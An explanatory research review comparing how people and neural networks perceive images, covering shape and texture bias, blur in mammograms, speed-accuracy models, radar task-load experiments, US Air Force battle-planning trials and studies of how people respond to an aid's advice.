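shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and four neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape (cat) or the texture (elephant), people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The networks chose it less than half the time, at 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16.

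Networks probably learn texture because it is enough for the task. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. The right answer was still among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers then gave every training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 percent. The network's design was the same, so the preference for texture must come largely from the training data. Similarly, if every missile launcher in a training set has the same camouflage, a detector can learn the camouflage instead of the launcher.

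### Problems with the conflicting pictures

The texture in these pictures covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that when the backgrounds were turned white and then gradually restored, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in step with the amount of background texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape and made the human shape score too high.

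Many of the pictures are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them and in a cleaner set made for the study. Agreement on the original pictures, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. On the cleaner pictures, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. If people cannot tell which texture a picture contains, their choice of the shape is weak evidence of which cue they prefer.

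A network that names the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80 and 20 percent. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

On the cleaner pictures, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, or almost none, compared with 0.77 on the original ones. But Kim and colleagues presented shape and texture in separate pictures, so they measured how well a network can use each cue, while Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue people and networks follow when the two conflict. The conflict experiment found a large gap between people and networks (96 versus 22 percent), but that gap does not measure how much each depends on texture in an ordinary photograph.

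### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by removing one cue and measuring the loss of accuracy. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second. The researchers disrupted shape by cutting the photograph into 9 or 36 squares and shuffling them. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine patterns but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

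The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
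| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but lost nearly three quarters of it when the pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and have no built-in bias towards texture. Smoothing the texture reduced the network's accuracy by about 20 percent and people's by only 2 percent. The experiment is good evidence that texture does not dominate, but it also suggests that this network relies on texture more than people do.

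A network can classify most images by texture when shape and texture conflict, and still be accurate when texture is removed. If shape and texture each identify an object, removing one leaves the other, but when they conflict, the answer can match only one of them. A small loss of accuracy after a cue is removed therefore does not prove that an observer ignores that cue when it is present.

Newer training more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy with 36 pieces, and CLIP came close to people in every column. Part of this improvement may come from familiarity, because some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with very high confidence, so the sample leaves out many that are hard for networks.

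### Same pieces, different objects

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used pairs of generated pictures to test whether observers recognise how an animal's parts fit together or only individual parts, such as an ear. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. An observer scores only by naming both correctly, and guessing among the nine categories would succeed on about 1 percent of pairs.

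The best of the 86 models approached the human score, while others were barely better than chance. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs did not predict which models would do well. Two ViT-B/16 models, which share the same size and general design, each classified about 75 percent of those photographs correctly. The one trained to match images with text got 78 percent of the pairs right, and the one trained on class labels got 24 percent.

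Training on painted textures, which had greatly raised shape bias, made little or no difference to this score. A network can evidently stop using texture without starting to use the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues also altered DINOv2, one of the better models, while it was running. When they let each part of the image combine only with its near neighbours in the middle layers, the score fell sharply, but it hardly changed when they let each part combine only with more distant ones.

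A missile launcher and a cargo truck can share a cab, wheels and paint, so a detector that recognises only the parts may confuse them when an analyst would not.

### Adding language

Vision-language models fall between the older networks and people on the conflicting pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found a shape bias of 53 to 74 percent when the models chose their answers from a list. Most models had a similar bias when they wrote captions instead. Much of this bias comes from the part of the model that processes the image. CLIP, which many of the models contain, scored about 60 percent on its own.

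Rewording the question also moved one model's shape bias from 49 to 72 percent, with little effect on its accuracy. The models date from the time of GPT-4V, and a limited search found no comparable figures for current commercial ones.

More recent work links language to the use of shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks favoured texture on a small set of pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, while networks guided by language during training shifted towards shape. Networks can also come to favour shape without language. On their cleaner pictures, Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape both in versions of CLIP and in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another approach, in which training is modelled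 on how human vision develops.

### Blurred mammograms

The people in the earlier experiments were naming everyday objects. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared networks with ten radiologists, who all read the same 720 breast-screening exams and judged whether each breast contained a cancer. The researchers used nine levels of blur, from none to enough to suppress detail finer than about 4 millimetres on the breast. Each radiologist read each exam once, at a randomly chosen level. Five networks, trained from different random starting points, judged every exam at every level.

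The table shows how blurring affected the ability to separate cancers from other cases.

| | Radiologists | Networks | Networks trained on blurred exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) | Worse | Worse | Still worse, especially with severe blur |
| Soft tissue lesions (such as masses) | Almost no change | Worse | About as good as on sharp exams |

For soft tissue lesions, the networks used fine detail that the radiologists did not need. The last column shows that the networks could also learn to do without it. For microcalcifications, mild blur made the radiologists perform worse, and more severe blur had little further effect. The networks performed well under mild blur, then declined steadily as the blur increased. In a 2020 preprint, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues took this as a sign that radiologists and networks used different detail, but in the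 published version they call the result inconclusive.

To find where this detail was, the researchers also had seven radiologists mark up to three suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the marked regions had a smaller effect. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore in areas the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

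That detail could be a real sign of disease or an accident of the training data. Makino and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate surgeons' marks on the skin with melanoma. Its false-positive rate rose by 40 percent in an outside test. In the preprint, they suggested that their own networks relied on the borders of soft tissue lesions, but they dropped this idea from the published version. It would not easily explain why the area outside the marked regions mattered so much.

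When the researchers pooled the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur. An overall comparison of analysts and a detector could likewise hide a difference that affects only one type of target.

The main weakness is that the exams included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the ten radiologists together gave about 33 readings of them at each level of blur. A statistical model filled in the combinations nobody had read. The study may have missed a slight decline in the radiologists' performance. The networks' decline is more certain and appeared in two different network designs.

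### Small changes that mislead networks

An adversarial image is an image altered, often very slightly, to make a network mislabel it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an elephant that a network identifies correctly before the image is altered and confidently labels a clock afterward. A person might dismiss the change as a harmless flaw in the picture.

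Veerabadran and colleagues found that such changes also shift people's choices slightly in the same direction. Elsayed and colleagues had reported a similar effect in 2018, in people who saw the pictures only briefly. People and networks therefore seem to share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the consequences are very different, because people's average choices can shift slightly while nearly everyone still calls the elephant an elephant.

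Earlier studies disagreed about how much people and networks have in common when they interpret misleading images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate how networks would label many kinds of these images, including some that resembled television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses, in which people used a superficial feature such as colour to pick from a short list of answers. When the researchers controlled for such details of the design, agreement fell nearly to chance. People can also anticipate a network's label without agreeing with it.

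### How models group objects

Two observers can name every object correctly and still disagree about which objects are alike. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking people and models to pick the odd one out of three pictures. In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish, but most models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

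The researchers then altered the models instead of the images. They had a collection of human odd-one-out judgments, but it covered too few pictures to retrain a large model directly. They used it to train a small addition to an existing model, and the resulting "teacher" model produced millions of human-like judgments about a much larger set of pictures. They then trained other models on those judgments.

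The table shows how often the models made the same choice as most people, in percent. Guessing would give 33.

| What the choice requires | Agreement between people | Models before retraining | Models after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing broadly different categories | 61.9 | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 65.9 | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 |
| Finding the boundary of a category | 89.2 | 70.4 to 93.7 | Up to 93.2 |

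The models were already good at telling categories apart, which much of their training had rewarded, but they were much worse at capturing the broad relations between categories. One model, for example, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar colour, texture or background. After retraining, it placed lizards near other animals. The retrained models' agreement with people could exceed people's agreement with each other because the researchers scored the models against the majority's choice. Two general-purpose models that Google has since replaced, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better models had before retraining, or slightly better.

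Retraining also helped with other tasks. When models learned a new class from a single example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On natural photographs that models often mislabel, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models also became less certain about the choices that took people longer. Before retraining, this pattern was almost absent for broad categories. These gains suggest that the way models organise objects contributes both to their errors and to their disagreements with people. They do not show that a retrained model would be more useful to an analyst, because it might share the analyst's errors more often.

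### From altered images to operational ones

An observer may fail on an altered picture because the change removed useful information, or because the picture is unlike any the observer has seen. Shuffling the pieces of a photograph breaks up the object but also adds a grid of false edges. Training a network on the altered pictures helps separate the two explanations, as it did for the blurred mammograms. Researchers can hardly do this with radiologists, who already have years of experience with sharp images.

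A cue that matters in one test may also matter much less in actual use. ResNet-50 favoured texture by a wide margin in the conflict experiment, but real trucks nearly always have the texture of a truck, so this preference may rarely change how it classifies them.

How much a network relies on a cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained networks on five collections of aerial and satellite images. Smoothing the texture harmed these networks more than it did networks for everyday photographs or medical images. Shuffling pieces of the image harmed them less than it did the photograph networks. This is probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. A vehicle detector might depend more on shape. The researchers did not test people on the overhead images, so the results do not show whether analysts rely on the same cues.

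Makino and colleagues argue that, for understanding perception, knowing exactly what an alteration removes is more important than making it realistic. An imagery unit that wants to predict failures in service also needs realism. Compressing video by known amounts would provide both, because the unit could measure the lost detail and its data links may already remove detail in the same way.

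## What timed experiments show about speed and depth

Many of the volunteers in the altered-image experiments saw each picture only briefly, and the researchers did not consider how long the networks took. Viewing time varies in service, and an analyst who has a minute may notice a tow cable they would miss in a second, and may then label the vehicle differently.

Speed is how quickly an observer answers. Depth is the amount and variety of evidence the observer uses. Gathering evidence takes time, so greater depth usually slows the answer, but the two can vary separately. For example, an officer can spend ten minutes rereading one radar return without learning anything new, and a program can check a track against dozens of databases in a second.

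### Gathering evidence up to a boundary

Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, reviews the drift-diffusion model, a widely used account of how people trade speed for accuracy when they choose between two answers. The observer receives a stream of noisy evidence, adds it up, and answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries. For an officer judging a radar track, the upper boundary might mean "hostile" and the lower one "friendly". In each short interval,

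change in total = drift × length of interval + random noise

Drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of one answer. It is high for a clear image and low for a hazy one. The boundary is the amount of evidence the observer requires before answering. An observer who expects hostile aircraft starts closer to the "hostile" boundary, which makes that answer quicker and more likely. Moving both boundaries further out makes the observer more careful about both answers, unlike moving the criterion in signal detection theory.

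*Semantic influences on object detection* explains that researchers usually set the noise to one, so that drift measures signal relative to noise. If the observer also starts midway between the boundaries, the formulas in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* become

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × drift × boundary))

mean time = (boundary ÷ drift) × tanh(drift × boundary)

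Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Drift towards the right answer | Boundary | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 5.4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 88% | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.0 |

With a drift of 0.5, doubling the boundary from 1 to 2 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points but more than triples the time. Raising it to 3 adds slightly more time than the first increase did, but only 7 points of accuracy.

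The fourth row reaches the same accuracy as the second in a quarter of the time because its evidence is twice as strong. A machine that answers faster than an analyst may be getting stronger evidence from the image, rather than deciding on less evidence. An investigator needs to measure both accuracy and time to tell which.

In the last two rows, the evidence favors the wrong answer, as it might with a good decoy, so waiting longer makes the observer wrong more often. Extra time averages out random noise, but only a different kind of evidence, such as a heat reading, can reveal the decoy. Depth therefore has to include the variety of evidence as well as the amount.

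Haste alone can also cause disagreement. Suppose two officers watch the same track with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 1, and the noise in their judgments is independent. They disagree 39 percent of the time. If both wait for a boundary of 2, they disagree only 21 percent of the time, although neither has changed how they interpret the evidence.

Zhang distinguishes tasks in which people answer when they are ready from tasks in which the experimenter decides when they must answer. Under the model, an observer with a fixed deadline of 3.0 units for every case is about 81 percent accurate, compared with 88 percent for an observer who chooses when to stop and takes 3.0 units on average. The fixed deadline gives clear cases more time than they need and others too little. A standard image network has a similar limitation, because it does the same amount of computation for a clear image as for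 an obscure one.

The simple model assumes two possible answers and a constant drift. If the quality of the evidence varies from case to case, accuracy levels off however long the observer waits. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* challenges the usual assumption that hurrying people changes only their boundary. Under time pressure, people may both gather less evidence and gather it differently.

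### Brief looks and long ones

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse people recognize objects when viewing time is limited. The researchers made 147 images of 51 objects, some upright and others turned to unusual angles, with no background. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise that interrupted further processing. Participants then chose between two labels. Later, they all saw the same images again for as long as they liked, about two seconds on average. Five image networks chose between the same labels.

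The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Networks, average of five | 99.6 | 67.1 |

A 40-millisecond limit reduced people's accuracy on unusual poses to about the level of the networks, but people and networks still made different mistakes. The researchers had chosen some poses that another network, EfficientNet, recognised and others that it did not. The five test networks got 80 percent of the first group right and 54 percent of the second, while people did about equally well on both, even at 40 milliseconds.

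In one image, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matches, while most people recognised it. Hurried people had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could tell them apart. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people relied on an object's overall structure and the networks on its details. They base this on looking through examples, so the evidence is weaker than that from the experiments that altered shape and texture directly.

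Choosing images that EfficientNet failed to recognise puts other networks at a disadvantage. But even on the poses EfficientNet had recognised, the best of the five networks scored 82 percent, while people with unlimited time were almost perfect. On all the unusual poses, the vision-language models of the time scored from 45.8 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 97.7 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which matched people with unlimited time. Newer models have since replaced them all.

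How much time people need depends on the image. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) tested people on ordinary objects, and those who saw an image for 100 milliseconds did 92 percent as well as those who saw it for two seconds. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used picture fragments with barely enough information to identify the object. Recognition rose from 32 percent after 200 milliseconds to 46 percent after 500, and people still did better with unlimited time than with two seconds. By analogy, an analyst may need only a glance to recognize a truck on an open road but several seconds to recognize one under a net.

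### Networks that can keep working

One likely reason people need longer for difficult images is recurrent processing, in which later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017), people could recognise objects that were mostly hidden, but did much worse when visual noise followed within about 100 milliseconds. The images for which the noise reduced accuracy most also produced slower responses in the visual areas of the brain. Ordinary feed-forward networks, which pass an image through their layers once, were poor at recognising the hidden objects. Adding recurrent connections, which let a network process its own output over several cycles, restored much of the lost accuracy.

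Engineers can also let a network answer partway through its layers or continue to a later one. In *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020) compared such a network with people on small photographs, adding enough noise to bring both into the same range of accuracy. The network's accuracy rose with computation in much the same way as people's accuracy rose with viewing time.

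*SATBench* (2022) extended this comparison to 148 people and four networks that can vary how much computation they use. People had to answer at a beep, and only answers close to it counted. They were more accurate when the beep came later. The researchers treated the number of arithmetic operations as the networks' equivalent of reaction time, and found that a design called a cascaded network was a promising match for people.

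These comparisons concern the average relation between time and accuracy. A more demanding test is whether a network takes longer on the same images that people do. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports a weak correlation of 0.15 between a network's processing time and people's reaction time, among the 60 percent of images that people labelled fastest. The reaction times included finding the right label on the screen and moving the mouse to it, which may have lowered the correlation.

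A task can benefit from recurrent processing without requiring it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for some visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers thought required it. *A temporal hierarchical feedforward model explains both the time and the accuracy* describes a feed-forward system that adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold made the system slower and more accurate, as in the drift-diffusion model.

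### Equal conditions

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that unequal conditions can make people and machines look more different than they are. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. For example, babies apparently expect things to fall, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys as if they did not know about gravity, apparently because they have poor control of their hands.

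Tests of people and networks can differ in timing and in the response options they allow. Feed-forward networks may be closer to the fast, early stages of human vision than to the slower thinking that follows, so Firestone suggests comparing them with people who have seen an image only briefly. A network that must choose from a fixed list may label an abstract pattern "crossword puzzle", which nobody would do if asked to describe it freely. When people had to choose from a few such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance, although the studies of misleading images described earlier differ on how strong this agreement is.

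Comparing people and networks fairly sometimes requires different versions of a task. When researchers cropped photographs to ever smaller patches, people's accuracy fell suddenly at a certain size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches using people's responses. When Funke and colleagues chose patches using a network's responses, its accuracy also fell suddenly, which suggests that the earlier result reflected how the patches were chosen rather than a basic difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

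Firestone accepts that some differences remain under fair conditions. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The people and the networks both had only two possible answers, and a handicap on people could not explain why people did better. The networks are now old, but the result is still an example of how a fair comparison can confirm a difference instead of removing it.

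The experiment with unusual poses supports part of Firestone's argument. Much of the gap in accuracy disappeared when people had little time, though the patterns of error still differed, so a comparison with unhurried people would have exaggerated the difference in early vision. Most of the earlier measurements of error consistency also used people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, so those scores measure divergence from people in a hurry. Analysts with more time may diverge from a machine on other images.

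*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models. For someone buying a decision aid, though, a test under equal conditions can be the wrong one, because people and machines in an operations room do not have the same time, labels or access to information. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm does not tire, and that a driver looking for pedestrians cannot set aside what they know about how pedestrians behave. If an analyst will have 30 seconds per image and free use of other intelligence, the buyer needs results under those conditions. A second test with equal time and labels could show how much of the difference between the analyst and the aid comes from the working conditions.

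### More tracks than a person can read

Operators also have to divide their time between cases. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (December 2026), Trevithick reported a US Air Force general's warning that the mental load was overwhelming operators in real time.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) used a simulated radar screen to measure how task load affects people. Participants clicked on each object to see information such as its speed, altitude, origin and response to an identification request, then followed a decision tree to label it "hostile" or "non-hostile". Following the tree identified 87 percent of hostile objects and mislabelled 4.6 percent of the others. Each participant had 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to label in each two-minute round, and the computer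 randomly labelled any they didn't finish.

A simple model matched the averages for the 18 participants to within 10 percentage points. It assumes that each object takes 12 seconds, so a person can finish ten in two minutes, and that the person follows the tree without mistakes. The table shows the resulting rates.

| Objects in two minutes | Read by the person | Labelled at random | Hits | False alarms |
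|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 87% | 5% |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 75% | 20% |

In the model, time pressure does not change how well people judge the objects they read. The extra errors come from the objects they never reached. Someone who saw only the hit and false-alarm rates might instead conclude that pressure had made people worse at telling hostile objects from harmless ones. In an operations room, an object nobody reached might have no human interpretation, or it might keep the machine's label without anyone checking it. Someone reading logs that record only the final label could mistake an unchecked label for agreement between person and machine.

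The true effect of load may be larger. Kaza and colleagues recruited 28 people but discarded the data of ten who completed less than 55 percent of their tasks. Some of those ten may have struggled most with the pace. A margin of 10 points is also wide enough to hide some hurried mistakes among the objects that people did read.

In a second experiment, with 14 valid participants, a program used a simpler version of the human decision tree, with some distinctions combined. It identified 81 percent of hostile objects, with 18 percent false alarms. The person's process was deeper and, at low loads, more accurate. According to the 12-second model, the person and the program would have the same hit rate at 12 objects, but the person would raise fewer false alarms. At 15 objects, the person would do worse on both measures.

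Kaza and colleagues then let the program pass some objects from each batch of 30 to the person. One method chose seven objects at random. The other chose the objects for which a human decision would most reduce the expected penalty for errors, allowing for how workload affects people. The second method had a clearly lower average penalty and rarely sent more than nine objects at once. Participants did not see the program's answers, so the experiment measures how well they read objects on their own, not how they respond to advice.

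### Battle plans in seconds

The best-known recent military comparisons of speed are the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials. In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in summer 2025, military staff and software matched weapons to targets. A general told reporters that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Per plan, the tools were about 400 times as fast. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as using the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

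*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's official account, describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both accounts could be true if the staff's plans contained about as many errors as the software's, but neither gives the staff's error rate. The official account also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and estimates that one adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

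Checking the plans would greatly reduce the machine's speed advantage. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, ten machine plans take just over ten minutes in total. Assuming the staff's own plans need no further check, the machine is then about five times as fast per plan, down from 400 times. Skipping the check would keep the full speed advantage but let faulty plans through.

DASH 3, held in autumn 2025, produced a much larger difference in quality. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best machine's plans met that standard. These percentages compare typical human performance with the best of several tools.

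People and machines received the same briefing before the trial, about 20 pages of documents ranging from the commander's aims to spreadsheets of weapons data. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* explains why they were still not on equal terms. The developers of the best tool had cleaned up the data and converted the written instructions into a form it could use. The people often forgot or misremembered the new material under pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space, cyber and electronic warfare. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately stressed the participants and replaced their usual networks and data with unclassified substitutes.

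The software had no experience of joint operations either. Still, DASH 3 mostly shows that a well-prepared program can apply a long, unfamiliar briefing faster and more reliably than people who have just read it. It does not show how the program would compare with experienced planners on problems they know. The experiment was also a weak test of the weather errors seen in DASH 2, because the simulation did not fully include weather and staff added events such as airfield closures by hand.

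More importantly for this report, both trials scored the viability of plans and did not measure how anyone interpreted sensor data. A person and a program could agree on what every radar track meant and still propose different attacks, or they could propose the same attack after identifying the target differently.

A later trial, in May 2026, was more relevant because its tools identified and categorised objects before matching weapons to them and proposing plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that, according to one battle manager, the software let his team finish five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one. The Air Force was still analysing the data and had not published scores for the identifications. Even with those scores, calculating how often the tools and people disagreed would require people's answers for the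 same objects.

### Are machines fast and people deep?

The common rule that machines are fast and people are deep fits the radar experiment well, because Kaza and colleagues gave the program a simpler decision tree. It fits DASH 3 less well, because the best tool there was faster than people and also used more of the briefing. If depth meant only the amount of evidence used, that tool would have been deeper too. People may still draw on more varied evidence, since an experienced officer can remember past operations and conversations that nobody has entered into a database, but DASH 3 gave its participants few chances to use such knowledge.

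People can also be fast. In the experiment with unusual poses, ordinary volunteers recognised 90 percent of upright objects after 40 milliseconds. Nearly everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects, and an analyst who has seen thousands of missile launchers may recognise one just as quickly, without consciously working through its features. A limited search found no timed test of this with imagery analysts or radar operators. If they do have this ability, it probably depends on familiar views, because the volunteers' accuracy at 40 milliseconds dropped to 70 percent when the objects were in unusual poses.

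Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, may take many seconds to interpret a difficult image. If a model took 20 seconds to interpret a frame from a drone filming at 30 frames per second, its description would be 600 frames old, and a truck moving at 50 kilometres per hour would have travelled about 280 metres. The delay would hardly matter for a parked truck. These figures are only an illustration, since the search also found no timed tests of reasoning models on live military video.

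A fast detector can scan every frame of live video and send only the doubtful ones to a slow model, much as the program in the radar experiment passed selected objects to a person. The slow model can then examine those frames in more depth, but it never receives frames in which the detector confidently missed something.

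## What people do when the aid disagrees with them

In most of the experiments described so far, people and machines answered separately. In actual use, an operator usually sees the aid's label and has to decide whether to keep their own reading or change it. They may accept the aid's advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is right or more reliable than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion.

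### Recording an answer before the advice

In the judge-then-advise design, a person interprets the input and records an answer, sees the machine's answer, and then records a final answer. The first two answers show whether the person and the machine disagree, and the third shows how the person responds. From the final answer alone, an investigator could not tell whether the person had agreed with the aid from the start or given in to it. Freeze probes often can't distinguish these two cases either.

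If there are only two possible answers, such as "friend" and "enemy", eight outcomes are possible.

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct, with no conflict | An error, made against the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Automation bias, if the person could have checked |
| Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion | Correct use of the advice |
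| Wrong | Wrong | Shared error, with no conflict | Correct, against the advice |

The person and the machine disagree only in the two middle rows. An experiment that counts every change of answer, or every refusal to change, therefore mixes cases where they disagree with cases where they don't.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this design with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

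Participants used a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, the features were partly obscured but could still be checked. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

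After each answer, a supposed teammate usually offered advice. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The table shows how often people changed their answers, in percent.

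| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advisers | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| AI algorithm | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Human analyst | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Extensively tested | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Still being tested | 4.6 | 11.4 |

Neither the cadets nor the public responded very differently to an AI and a person. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets' response was sensible given what the researchers had told them, but the advice was scripted, and its correctness did not depend on how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. If the advice was right half the time, as the design implies, it carried no information about a question with two answers, and anyone who could do better than guessing would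 have done best to ignore it.

The paper's descriptive tables give much higher rates of change, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. These tables cover every round with advice (2,072 for cadets and 6,254 for the public), not just the half or so in which the adviser disagreed. The lower figures might count changes from only half of the rounds, such as the easier ones, and divide them by the total. That would fit the numbers, but the paper does not explain the difference. On either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often than the public.

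### Were the cadets right to hold firm?

Changing an answer less often helps only when the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues therefore looked separately at the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

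The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's, and concludes that the groups did not differ and that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The aversion counts do not support either conclusion, because they appear to include everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer. Many of these people must have had the right answer already.

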